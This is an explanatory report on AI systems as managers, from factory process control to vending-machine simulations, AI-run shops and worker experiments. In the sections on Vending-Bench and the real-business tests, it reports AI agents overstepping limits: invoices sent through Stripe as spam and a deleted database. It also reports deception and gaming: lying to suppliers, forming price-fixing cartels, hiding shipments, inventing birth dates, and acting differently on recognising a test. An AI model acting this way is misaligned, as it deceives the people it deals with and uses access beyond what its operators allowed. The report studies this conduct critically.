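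A chemical plant is a harder test, because a mistake can ruin the product or cause an accident. In early 2022 the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column for 35 days. The system had to separate two liquids with similar boiling points, keeping the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, even as the weather disrupted the process. PID control and more advanced versions of it had never managed this, so operators had always set the valves by hand.

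The preparation took far longer than the test. According to Yokogawa (2022), the system first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its decisions against old operating records, including how it would have responded to past problems. Next they fed it live data, and veteran operators judged its instructions. This was in effect a shadow trial, like the one Project Bluebird planned for air traffic. The system controlled the real valves only after that, with the plant's existing emergency shutdowns still in place. The whole project took 18 months.

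During the 840-hour test, people only had to monitor the column, and all of the product was good enough to sell. A Yokogawa manager told Indian Chemical News that the AI took over two valves that operators had previously worked by hand. It was not given control of the plant's production plan, purchasing or staff, so headlines about AI running a chemical plant overstated its role.

The system kept running after the test, and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, formally adopted it after nearly a year of use. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it worked across a 40°C range in outdoor temperature, and that the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It also used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so if that steam made up 1% of the plant's costs, the saving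 would be 0.4% of total costs.

Yokogawa then applied AI to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several of its AI controllers now work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. The plant washes the gas with a chemical called amine, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse. The companies extended the AI's control in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results, still under evaluation, of 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity and far fewer interventions by operators. In November 2026, the company began selling a new version of its main plant-control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Direct control by AI therefore became a commercial product less than five years after its first use.

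All these performance figures come from the companies that built or bought the systems. The pattern is still believable because each system, like those that run metros and traffic lights, controls a narrow process and can fall back on simpler equipment.

### Tesla's mistake

Companies can also automate too much. In 2017 Tesla began making its Model 3 on a line that used robots for many jobs other carmakers leave to people, especially in final assembly. It aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but made only 2,425 in the entire last quarter. It reached 5,000 in a week at the end of June 2018, six months late.

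Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that delivered parts to the line, put people back into some of the robots' jobs, and built another assembly line under a giant tent. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called excessive automation "my mistake" and added that "humans are underrated". Automation wasn't the only cause of the production delay. Tesla had also blamed a contractor's poor work on the battery line, which its own engineers had to redo.

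One Tesla robot was meant to place fluffy fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs, but it was bad at picking them up and held up production while engineers tried to fix it. When somebody eventually asked what the mats were for, the battery team thought they reduced noise, and the noise team thought they prevented fires. Tesla compared cars with and without the mats and dropped them when nobody could hear a difference.

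The robot failed at physical work, but the expensive mistake was the management decision to automate a step the car didn't need. If the robot had placed the mats well, that mistake would have stayed hidden. Automating management by giving software a target for each existing step runs into the same problem, because a good manager sometimes has to ask whether a step should exist.

### Are AI agents taking over coordination?

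Since 2025, several technology companies have promised AI agents that would do more of this coordinating work. *The dawn of agentic autonomy in factories* (Panigrahi, 2026) describes 2026 as the year car plants move from experimental pilots to systems that reason independently. The companies make very different kinds of claims.

Norbert Jung, who runs a Bosch business that develops factory software, writes in *Factory 2030 runs on more than code* (2025) that a scheduling agent can reshuffle shifts, reassign workers and tell everyone about the change. The chip company NVIDIA (2026) has published a blueprint in which a team of agents investigates production problems, such as a failed circuit board. It cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned stoppages cost an average large plant $253 million a year, though this is not an estimate of what the agents would save. Hitachi (2026) says it will work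 with NVIDIA on agents for "end-to-end autonomous operations".

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check on these claims. It reviews 88 publications on industrial agents built on large AI models and rates how close each system was to real use. Three-quarters of the systems were at the laboratory test or demonstration stage. Only eight (9.1%) had reached the last stage, which runs from prototypes in a working environment to full operation.

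| Source | What it reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jung | One agent saves about €1 million per plant a year | Company figure, with no method given |
| Siemens and PepsiCo, as quoted by Zhang | 20% more throughput and 10–15% lower capital spending | Company figures for redesigning plants with the help of simulation |
| NVIDIA | Agents can investigate production problems | Design for other firms to build on |
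| Hitachi | Agents will run operations from end to end | Promise |
| Henkel and colleagues | 8 of 88 published systems had reached the deployment stage | Independent count of publications |

Most of the agents in the review don't manage anything. About 81% of the publications describe agents that assist a user, for example by answering a technician's questions, while 17% cover planning and 12.5% scheduling. Planning was far more common among the older software agents that an earlier review covered. Henkel and colleagues suspect that engineers avoid using the new agents for planning because they tend to make things up. Another likely reason is that factories already have good scheduling software. A language model has little to add to a scheduling method like Johnson's rule, although it could be useful for phoning customers.

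The review's age is an important weakness. It relies on a search for papers done in September 2025, and AI agents have improved enormously since then. Companies may also be using systems they haven't written about. The 9.1% is a share of published research, so the share of factories that use such agents could be higher or lower. But it is up to companies to provide the evidence, and a saving of €1 million is only 0.5% of the annual cost of running a €200 million-a-year plant. Plants also often clean up their data and add sensors when they install an agent, and those changes could save money on their own.

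Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, makes the best argument that AI differs from earlier factory automation. Earlier waves took over physical work and routine decisions, but people still worked out what a customer really needed, assigned the work, found the causes of faults and settled conflicts between cost, quality and speed. Zhang argues that large AI models are the first technology suited to these tasks, because they can interpret a vague goal and aren't limited to choices that a designer listed in advance.

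Zhang also says that none of it is reliable enough yet to run unsupervised in a plant. Negotiation looks especially weak, and only three of the 88 publications in the review showed agents doing it. Even if agents become good at all of this, Zhang wants people to keep setting the goals and auditing the results, for accountability. That division seems sensible for now, though it would still leave agents with most of a production planner's daily work.

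### What is good management worth?

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that measured how much textile factories near Mumbai, India, gained from better human management. Fourteen plants, chosen at random, received five months of free help from a consulting firm. Another six received only the first month, in which the consultants diagnosed problems, and served as the comparison group.

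The consultants introduced up to 38 practices, most of them very basic. Plants began to record every defect and its cause, maintain their looms on a schedule, hold a short daily meeting to discuss the figures, and keep track of their yarn, which some had previously kept in full storerooms without listing it. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants, and Bloom and colleagues estimated that annual profit rose by roughly $300,000 per plant. With only 20 plants the estimate is imprecise, but random selection makes it much stronger evidence than any of the figures for AI agents.

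The consultants' 17% productivity gain is a useful comparison because productivity covers everything a plant makes and uses, while the savings from AI control apply to one part of the energy or materials bill. But these plants were badly run to begin with, and a well-managed factory would have less to gain from any new manager. An AI agent that raised productivity by 3% in a good German car-parts plant might be a better manager than the consultants were.

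The trial also suggests that machines might have an edge in keeping good practices going. Many of the owners had never heard of the practices or didn't believe they would be profitable, so they needed convincing more than they needed clever decisions. About nine years after the experiment, researchers found that the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. Two of the most common explanations were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time. Software can keep logging defects and sending daily reminders about loom maintenance even when a manager leaves or the directors are busy. It may already be better than most people at keeping up this kind of routine, although people still have to repair the looms.

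## What happens when an AI agent runs a business?

AI agents can now run a simulated vending machine at a profit for a year, but with real money they have mostly made losses. The factory systems each controlled one narrow process, whereas an agent that runs even a tiny shop has to do most of a manager's jobs at once. It has to choose the stock, set prices, bargain with suppliers, answer complaints and sometimes direct staff. A shop also produces accounts, which are harder to dispute than a demonstration.

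### A simulated year

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in business, runs the best-known simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, so unsold stock doesn't count.

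Some of the simulated suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch. Good suppliers can go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. No single step is difficult, but running the business for a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has to keep track of everything throughout.

Early AI agents often couldn't run a business. The first *Vending-Bench* paper (Petersson, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

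In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Arena scores are not comparable with solo scores because rivals take customers and push down prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for both versions, with six solo runs for each new model and four Arena games among the three.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the September Arena |
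|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not play |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Did not play |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Did not play |

News reports have mixed up the solo and contest results. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won a contest in July with a balance of $11,182, but that is its solo score. The Japanese site TechFeed puts its contest balance at about $7,000, slightly behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

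Small gaps in the table mean little with so few runs. For example, Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 for Opus 5's average, more than three times the model's lead over Grok 4.7. The scores also leave out the fees for using the AI, which are $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from $1,087 to $381.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

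Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, based on $206 a day for 302 days (about $62,200). It assumed that the player would sell family-size bags of Doritos, the most profitable item that models had found in the first runs. The player would also bargain suppliers down to half price and use the first 60 days of sales data to work out how best to fill the machine. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the estimate.

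Epoch AI treats the $63,000 estimate as what a strong human strategy could reach, and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This goes too far, because nobody has earned that much in the simulation. The estimate assumes the player gets everything at half price. The suppliers are also AI models, so a player might score even higher by tricking them into giving goods away, which would not be good management.

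The only measured human baseline is one person, who played the first version of the test for five hours and finished with $844, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. So AI either passed people at running a vending machine in early 2025 or is still far behind them, depending on the human baseline used. Having a few experienced vending operators play the current version would settle this fairly cheaply.

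The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years from GPT-6 Astra's result to reach $63,000, though AI progress on other tests has rarely followed a straight line.

### Lying and price-fixing

Many of the agents lie to make money. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its own supplier for but not gotten. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former supplier's prices.

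Andon Labs also found other kinds of misconduct. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

In the Arena, some agents fix prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later reconsidered it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Cartel members also broke their agreements. In the July contest, according to TechFeed, Opus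 5 did so 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once.

The obvious explanation is the agents' instructions, which make their bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of success. A news report on the earlier Opus 4.6, carried by Radio Royal, points out that the model had a clear incentive and did as it was told. A human trader with the same instructions and no fear of the law might also invent quotes.

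But models given the same instruction behave differently. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it has the highest score so far. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although it did lie to suppliers. So the instruction gives models a reason to misbehave, but it doesn't make misconduct inevitable.

Another explanation is that the models often recognise that they are in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. This explanation is reassuring only if models can always tell a test from a real business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established that they can, TechFeed reports. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, but it measured this in its own audits, which didn't have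 the model run a business for a year.

A fairer test of the instruction would be to run each model under two briefs, one that mentions only the bank balance and one that also forbids deception and collusion. If the lying stopped under the second brief, an employer could prevent most of it by adding a sentence to the brief. If it continued, the employer would need to check the agent's emails.

Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. The model recalled details from the paper about the test. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. Mollick called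 this model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, and its rank is weak evidence of how it would run a real vending machine.

### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

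Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius, the AI agent running the business, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

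For about a day it also claimed to be a person. It said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when employees objected, it sent emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's December report on it, *Project Vend* (2025), says that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had also given Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost and payment links that let it collect money before ordering.

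One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both became realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters. The consultants in the Indian textile factories also found that simple routines brought large gains.

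The evidence that any single change helped is weak, though, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same months. Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped the business even without those changes.

Claudius was still easy to fool. It and its AI boss were ready to sign a contract to sell onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire and the wage was well below California's minimum. *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing a machine in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

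These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. Most of the customers knew about the experiment. Some were trying to break it, which made conditions harsher than in ordinary trade, but the machines also had customers who were colleagues and found them amusing, an advantage few ordinary shops have.

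### Can an AI manage other workers?

In the second phase, Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

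Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had the same blind spots and also missed the problem with the onion contract. Another agent, which made T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, partly because it had a separate job.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a controlled study of software repair, reports similar results. A manager model that couldn't edit code directed a worker model that could. A strong manager with a weak worker fixed 62% of the bugs, about as many as the strong model fixed alone (60%). A weak manager with an equally weak worker fixed 42%, slightly fewer than the worker fixed alone (44%). The manager helped mainly by exploring the problem and planning the work. When it only reviewed what the worker had done, the gain was about two percentage points.

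If this holds outside software, a company gains little by having one copy of an agent approve another copy's work. It might gain more by having an expensive model plan the work and cheaper ones carry it out. But fixing bugs is an easy case, because the tests show at once whether a fix works.

Masters and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an office in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*. Their manager agents had to break a goal into tasks, assign them to simulated people and AI agents, follow progress and change the plan when necessary. Across 20 workflows, managers built on GPT-5 struggled to finish the work while obeying the constraints and keeping the total time down. GPT-5 is now well out of date, and newer models might do much better. But the simulation also leaves out some hard parts of managing, such as employees who say a task is going well when it isn't.

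### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs went from a vending machine to shops and cafés within a year. Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. According to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*, Luna had $100,000 to spend on a lease, stock and wages, negotiated with suppliers, and hired people to work in the shop.

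Five months later the shop was losing money fast. According to Slashdot's summary, a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September and found no customers and nothing useful to buy. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses are partly advertising spending, but Luna was still failing at the task of running a shop, because the shop had no customers.

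In August Luna made headlines for firing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

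So Luna did not have the authority to fire anyone. It was at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine recommends and a person decides. The dismissal seems defensible, since few employers would put up with lateness on three-quarters of shifts. It is more worrying that Luna did so little until people prompted it. A manager that has to be told to look at the attendance record saves the owner less work than it seems to. The staff may not mind, since Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, describes them as content, but that doesn't settle how people in general fare under such managers.

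The Stockholm café also opened in April, with an agent named Mona in charge. The Associated Press reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in early sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone to unavoidable setup costs, but Mona had also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a very small café, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, adds that Mona closed some business deals and accepted a loss on one event for publicity. Without full accounts, nobody outside Andon Labs can tell how much of the spending was waste.

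### Real money and no help

In September 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs published a harsher test. It gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take card payments, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that after 72 hours the agents had sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and earned no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself.

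Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked software projects for faults. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email providers blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails a customer whenever a business issues an invoice, and sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales technique. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them advertisements for a CV-writing service, up to three times a day according to one recipient. Later, it also used invoices to get around its email limit.

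When the researchers learned of the complaints, they stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. The agents had access to Stripe so that customers could pay them, and nobody had thought to forbid them from using it to send mail. Replit's assistant deleted a database in much the same way, by using its access to do something it wasn't authorized to do.

The seven businesses spent about $360, while running the models that managed them cost around $2,800, nearly eight times as much. A small business would need very good sales to cover that management cost.

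Andon Labs designed its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, to prevent this kind of spam. In the test, published on 5 December, three current models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the main rules: no unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

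| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that closed all five businesses on the first morning would have beaten it, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model manages best.

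Fable 5.2's results are more informative because they show that it could make sales but paid too much to find each customer. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711, or $2.45 for every dollar of sales, much of it on advertising. Its best-selling business, same-day funeral programme printing, took $338 from two sales and still lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses.

### Could people have done better?

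Andon Labs' founders have argued that people could hardly do better than their agents, and the conditions were indeed difficult. Many new shops lose money in their first months, San Francisco rents are high, and three days is very little time to build a business from nothing. A person with $1,000 and 77 hours might well have lost some of the money too.

The accounts still contain losses that an ordinary manager would probably have avoided, such as thousands of gloves bought for a café with a tiny kitchen. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost as much as Fable spent, though filling the extra orders would have added costs. The comparison is rough because the typical figure presumably includes established businesses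 that customers already trust.

Choosing the business is also part of a manager's job. If nobody could make money from a shop that sells nothing useful in an expensive district, a good manager would change the stock or tell the owner to give up the lease. The founders' claim is a better defence of Luna's daily work than of the decisions about what kind of shop to run.

People did better than AI agents where researchers measured both on a comparable task. The AI company Skyfall built *Mini Amusement Parks* (2025), a simulation in which players choose rides, set prices and hire staff. Human players outperformed the AI agents by 6.5 times on the easy setting and 9.8 times on medium. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the test shows that collecting human results is practical. Andon Labs could do the same for real shops by giving a few experienced shopkeepers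 the same budget and a similar lease. A fair comparison would need many shops, because luck affects each one so much.

Skyfall also plans to buy an existing company and put an AI in charge of it. This would be a better test than a new shop in one respect, because the company would already have customers, trained staff and past accounts for comparison. But the results would be easy to misread, because loyal customers could keep profits up for a year under a poor manager, and experienced staff might correct the AI's mistakes without anybody recording it. Skyfall would learn more if it logged every decision that people changed or refused to carry out.

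### What newer models have fixed

The best agents no longer lose track of a simulated business. On Vending-Bench 2, the top models use their tools at a steady rate for the whole year, whereas in early 2025 every model had runs that collapsed. Agents also sell below cost less often, though in Project Vend this was partly because the agent was shown what each item had cost.

Other faults depend more on the model than on its age. In the December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, but GPT-6 Astra, from the same company and generation, did not. Models also differ in gullibility. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier Claude models but sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent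 wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". An owner therefore has to test each model for honesty and gullibility, and test again after every upgrade.

Of the agents' weaknesses, poor initiative has lasted longest. Claudius ignored an easy profit on soft drinks in 2025, and Luna needed a reminder about its own lateness policy in 2026. Nearly all of Bottleneck's agents chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times in a test that allowed none. Owners can fix part of this with scheduled reminders, just as Anthropic fixed Claudius's prices with a checklist. But an owner has to know what to schedule, such as a check of the attendance record, and working that out is part of the manager's job.

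## How do people fare under a machine boss?

Luna managed a single shop, and people at Andon Labs carried out the one dismissal it recommended. Much simpler software already manages millions of drivers, couriers and warehouse workers, sometimes with more authority than Luna had. In experiments, people mostly work as hard for a machine as for a human manager, but they tend to feel that others respect their job less. In one study, they also accepted much lower pay without losing motivation.

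### What the software measures

Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, write Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Each of these decisions uses different data, and a warehouse collects different data from a ride-hailing app:

| Decision | Ride-hailing | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
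| Assigning work | Positions of drivers and passengers, expected pick-up time | Orders, where items are stored, where each worker is |
| Rating | Passengers' stars, share of trips the driver accepts or cancels | Items scanned per hour, gaps between scans |
| Pay | Distance, time, local demand | Usually hours worked, sometimes with a bonus for speed |
| Dismissal | Low average rating, complaints, signs of fraud | Repeated warnings for low speed or long gaps |

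Most of the warehouse data comes from the scanner that directs a worker to the next item. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* that firms like Amazon track workers' movements with wearable devices, and that call centres monitor calls, screens and keystrokes.

A simple rule applied to this data can be harsh on newcomers. Suppose an app drops any driver whose average falls below 4.6 stars out of 5, and that 5% of passengers give one star regardless of the driver and the rest give five. A driver with 20 ratings would be dropped if at least three were one-star, which would happen to about one new driver in 13 by chance alone. A driver with 500 ratings would need 51 one-star ratings, which almost never happens by chance. A human supervisor might notice that a newcomer's three complaints all came from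 one rainy Friday night, but the average doesn't show that.

Some warehouse software has even automated dismissals. In 2019 The Verge reported on a letter in which an Amazon lawyer described a system that tracked each worker's speed and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon had fired about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in just over a year. The company said supervisors could override the system, which would put it at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, two levels above Luna.

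### How common is it?

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, but algorithmic management has also spread to ordinary firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries (MindLounge, *Is the algorithm your boss?*, 2026). It found that adoption had reached 90% in the United States and 79% across the European countries surveyed (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, *AI and jobs*, 2025).

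These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. The OECD counts software that only partly automates a manager's task, so a firm that schedules shifts with software may be counted alongside a ride-hailing app. The survey shows that most firms use software for some management tasks, but not how much authority the software has.

The same review cites surveys in which 23% of workers said that such systems had reduced their job satisfaction and 29% were uncomfortable with the monitoring. It also lists more intense work, less security and less autonomy as harms found in the wider research. Much of that research is case studies with no comparison group, so some of these workers might have been just as unhappy under a demanding human manager.

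### Do people work differently for a machine?

Experiments can answer this better because researchers assign managers at random. For *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to fill in a 100-question personality test. They told some workers that a researcher would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and others that an algorithm would. A $1.30 bonus depended on the judgment. Both managers used the same criteria.

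The choice of manager made almost no difference. Under the algorithm, 63.9% of people did the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher, and the two groups reported similar motivation. The next day, the team deliberately gave the wrong verdict to half of the people who returned. Serious workers who wrongly lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, but no more so when the algorithm had made the mistake than when the researcher had. They were also about equally willing to take a similar job in both cases.

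In the same study, 66% of 488 people surveyed in Britain disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, compared with 34.5% who objected to AI assistants and 29.6% who objected to AI co-workers. Opposition was closely linked to fears of losing autonomy and having no way to appeal, and much less to doubts about the AI's competence.

Dong and colleagues favour the explanation that the gap exists because people are bad at predicting how they will feel. But the experiment tested only a very mild form of management. The "AI manager" was a short script that made one decision about a 15-minute job, and the human manager was just as distant. Nobody lost a shift or had to ask for time off. The British respondents were probably imagining a boss with power over their careers, so the experiment does little to show that their fears were mistaken.

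### Paying people less without losing them

In their later study, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues built a more demanding workplace in the video game Minecraft. Each of 382 players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe while a manager watched. After each round, the manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated advanced | Average pay per round | Effect on motivation |
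|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 46% | 29 cents | Baseline |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 31% | 26 cents | No clear change |
| AI using fixed rules | 11% | 1% | 18 cents | No clear change |
| AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 47% | 1% | 11 cents | Fell |

Players rated their own skill at a level that would have earned them about 28 cents a round, so the human managers paid roughly what players expected. The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet players didn't find it less fair or lose motivation. Dong and colleagues, who call this result a route to "silent exploitation", think people react less emotionally to a low rating from a machine because they don't take it as a sign of disrespect.

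The spread of pay may also have mattered. The rule-based AI gave nearly everyone the middle rating, so only 11% of its ratings paid nothing, compared with 23% of the human managers' ratings. Almost half of the harsher AI's ratings paid nothing, and motivation fell. People may tolerate low but even pay better than unpredictable pay, whether a person or an AI sets it. To tell the two explanations apart, a further study could have human managers give exactly the same ratings as the rule-based AI.

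The players were mostly young men, worked for about 40 minutes and couldn't talk to one another. Real workers compare payslips, and some join unions. Still, the result means that a calm workforce is weak evidence that a machine manager treats people fairly.

### Status and awards

A machine boss can also change what people think their job is worth. In the last of five experiments in *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (2024), Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues asked 202 Americans to invent a name for a coffee shop. GPT-3, an early language model, commented on each person's idea, asked for a better one and scored it out of 50. The same software managed everyone, but the researchers told about half the participants that their manager was a person.

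Those who knew their manager was an algorithm rated their status in the company's eyes at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 3.63 in the other group. They also felt treated with less respect (4.95 against 5.49). They trusted their manager less at first, but after the task the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant. The loss of status didn't shrink with experience. Earlier experiments in the series suggest that people feel this loss because they assume a machine can manage only simple work, so having one as a boss implies that their job is simple.

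GPT-3 is very old, but a better model wouldn't necessarily close the gap between the two groups, because they had the same manager and only the label differed. But what people assume about a manager labeled as AI could fade as AI becomes known for difficult work. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a 2026 model.

Staff ratings of a manager can also depend on whether the manager rewarded them. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) reports experiments in which 556 people solved a puzzle in teams of three. A human or AI manager then gave one member of each team a 50p award for best player. The players didn't know that the winner was chosen at random. Winners rated the manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, and losers rated the manager lower on all three. Losers were especially harsh on AI managers presented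 as female.

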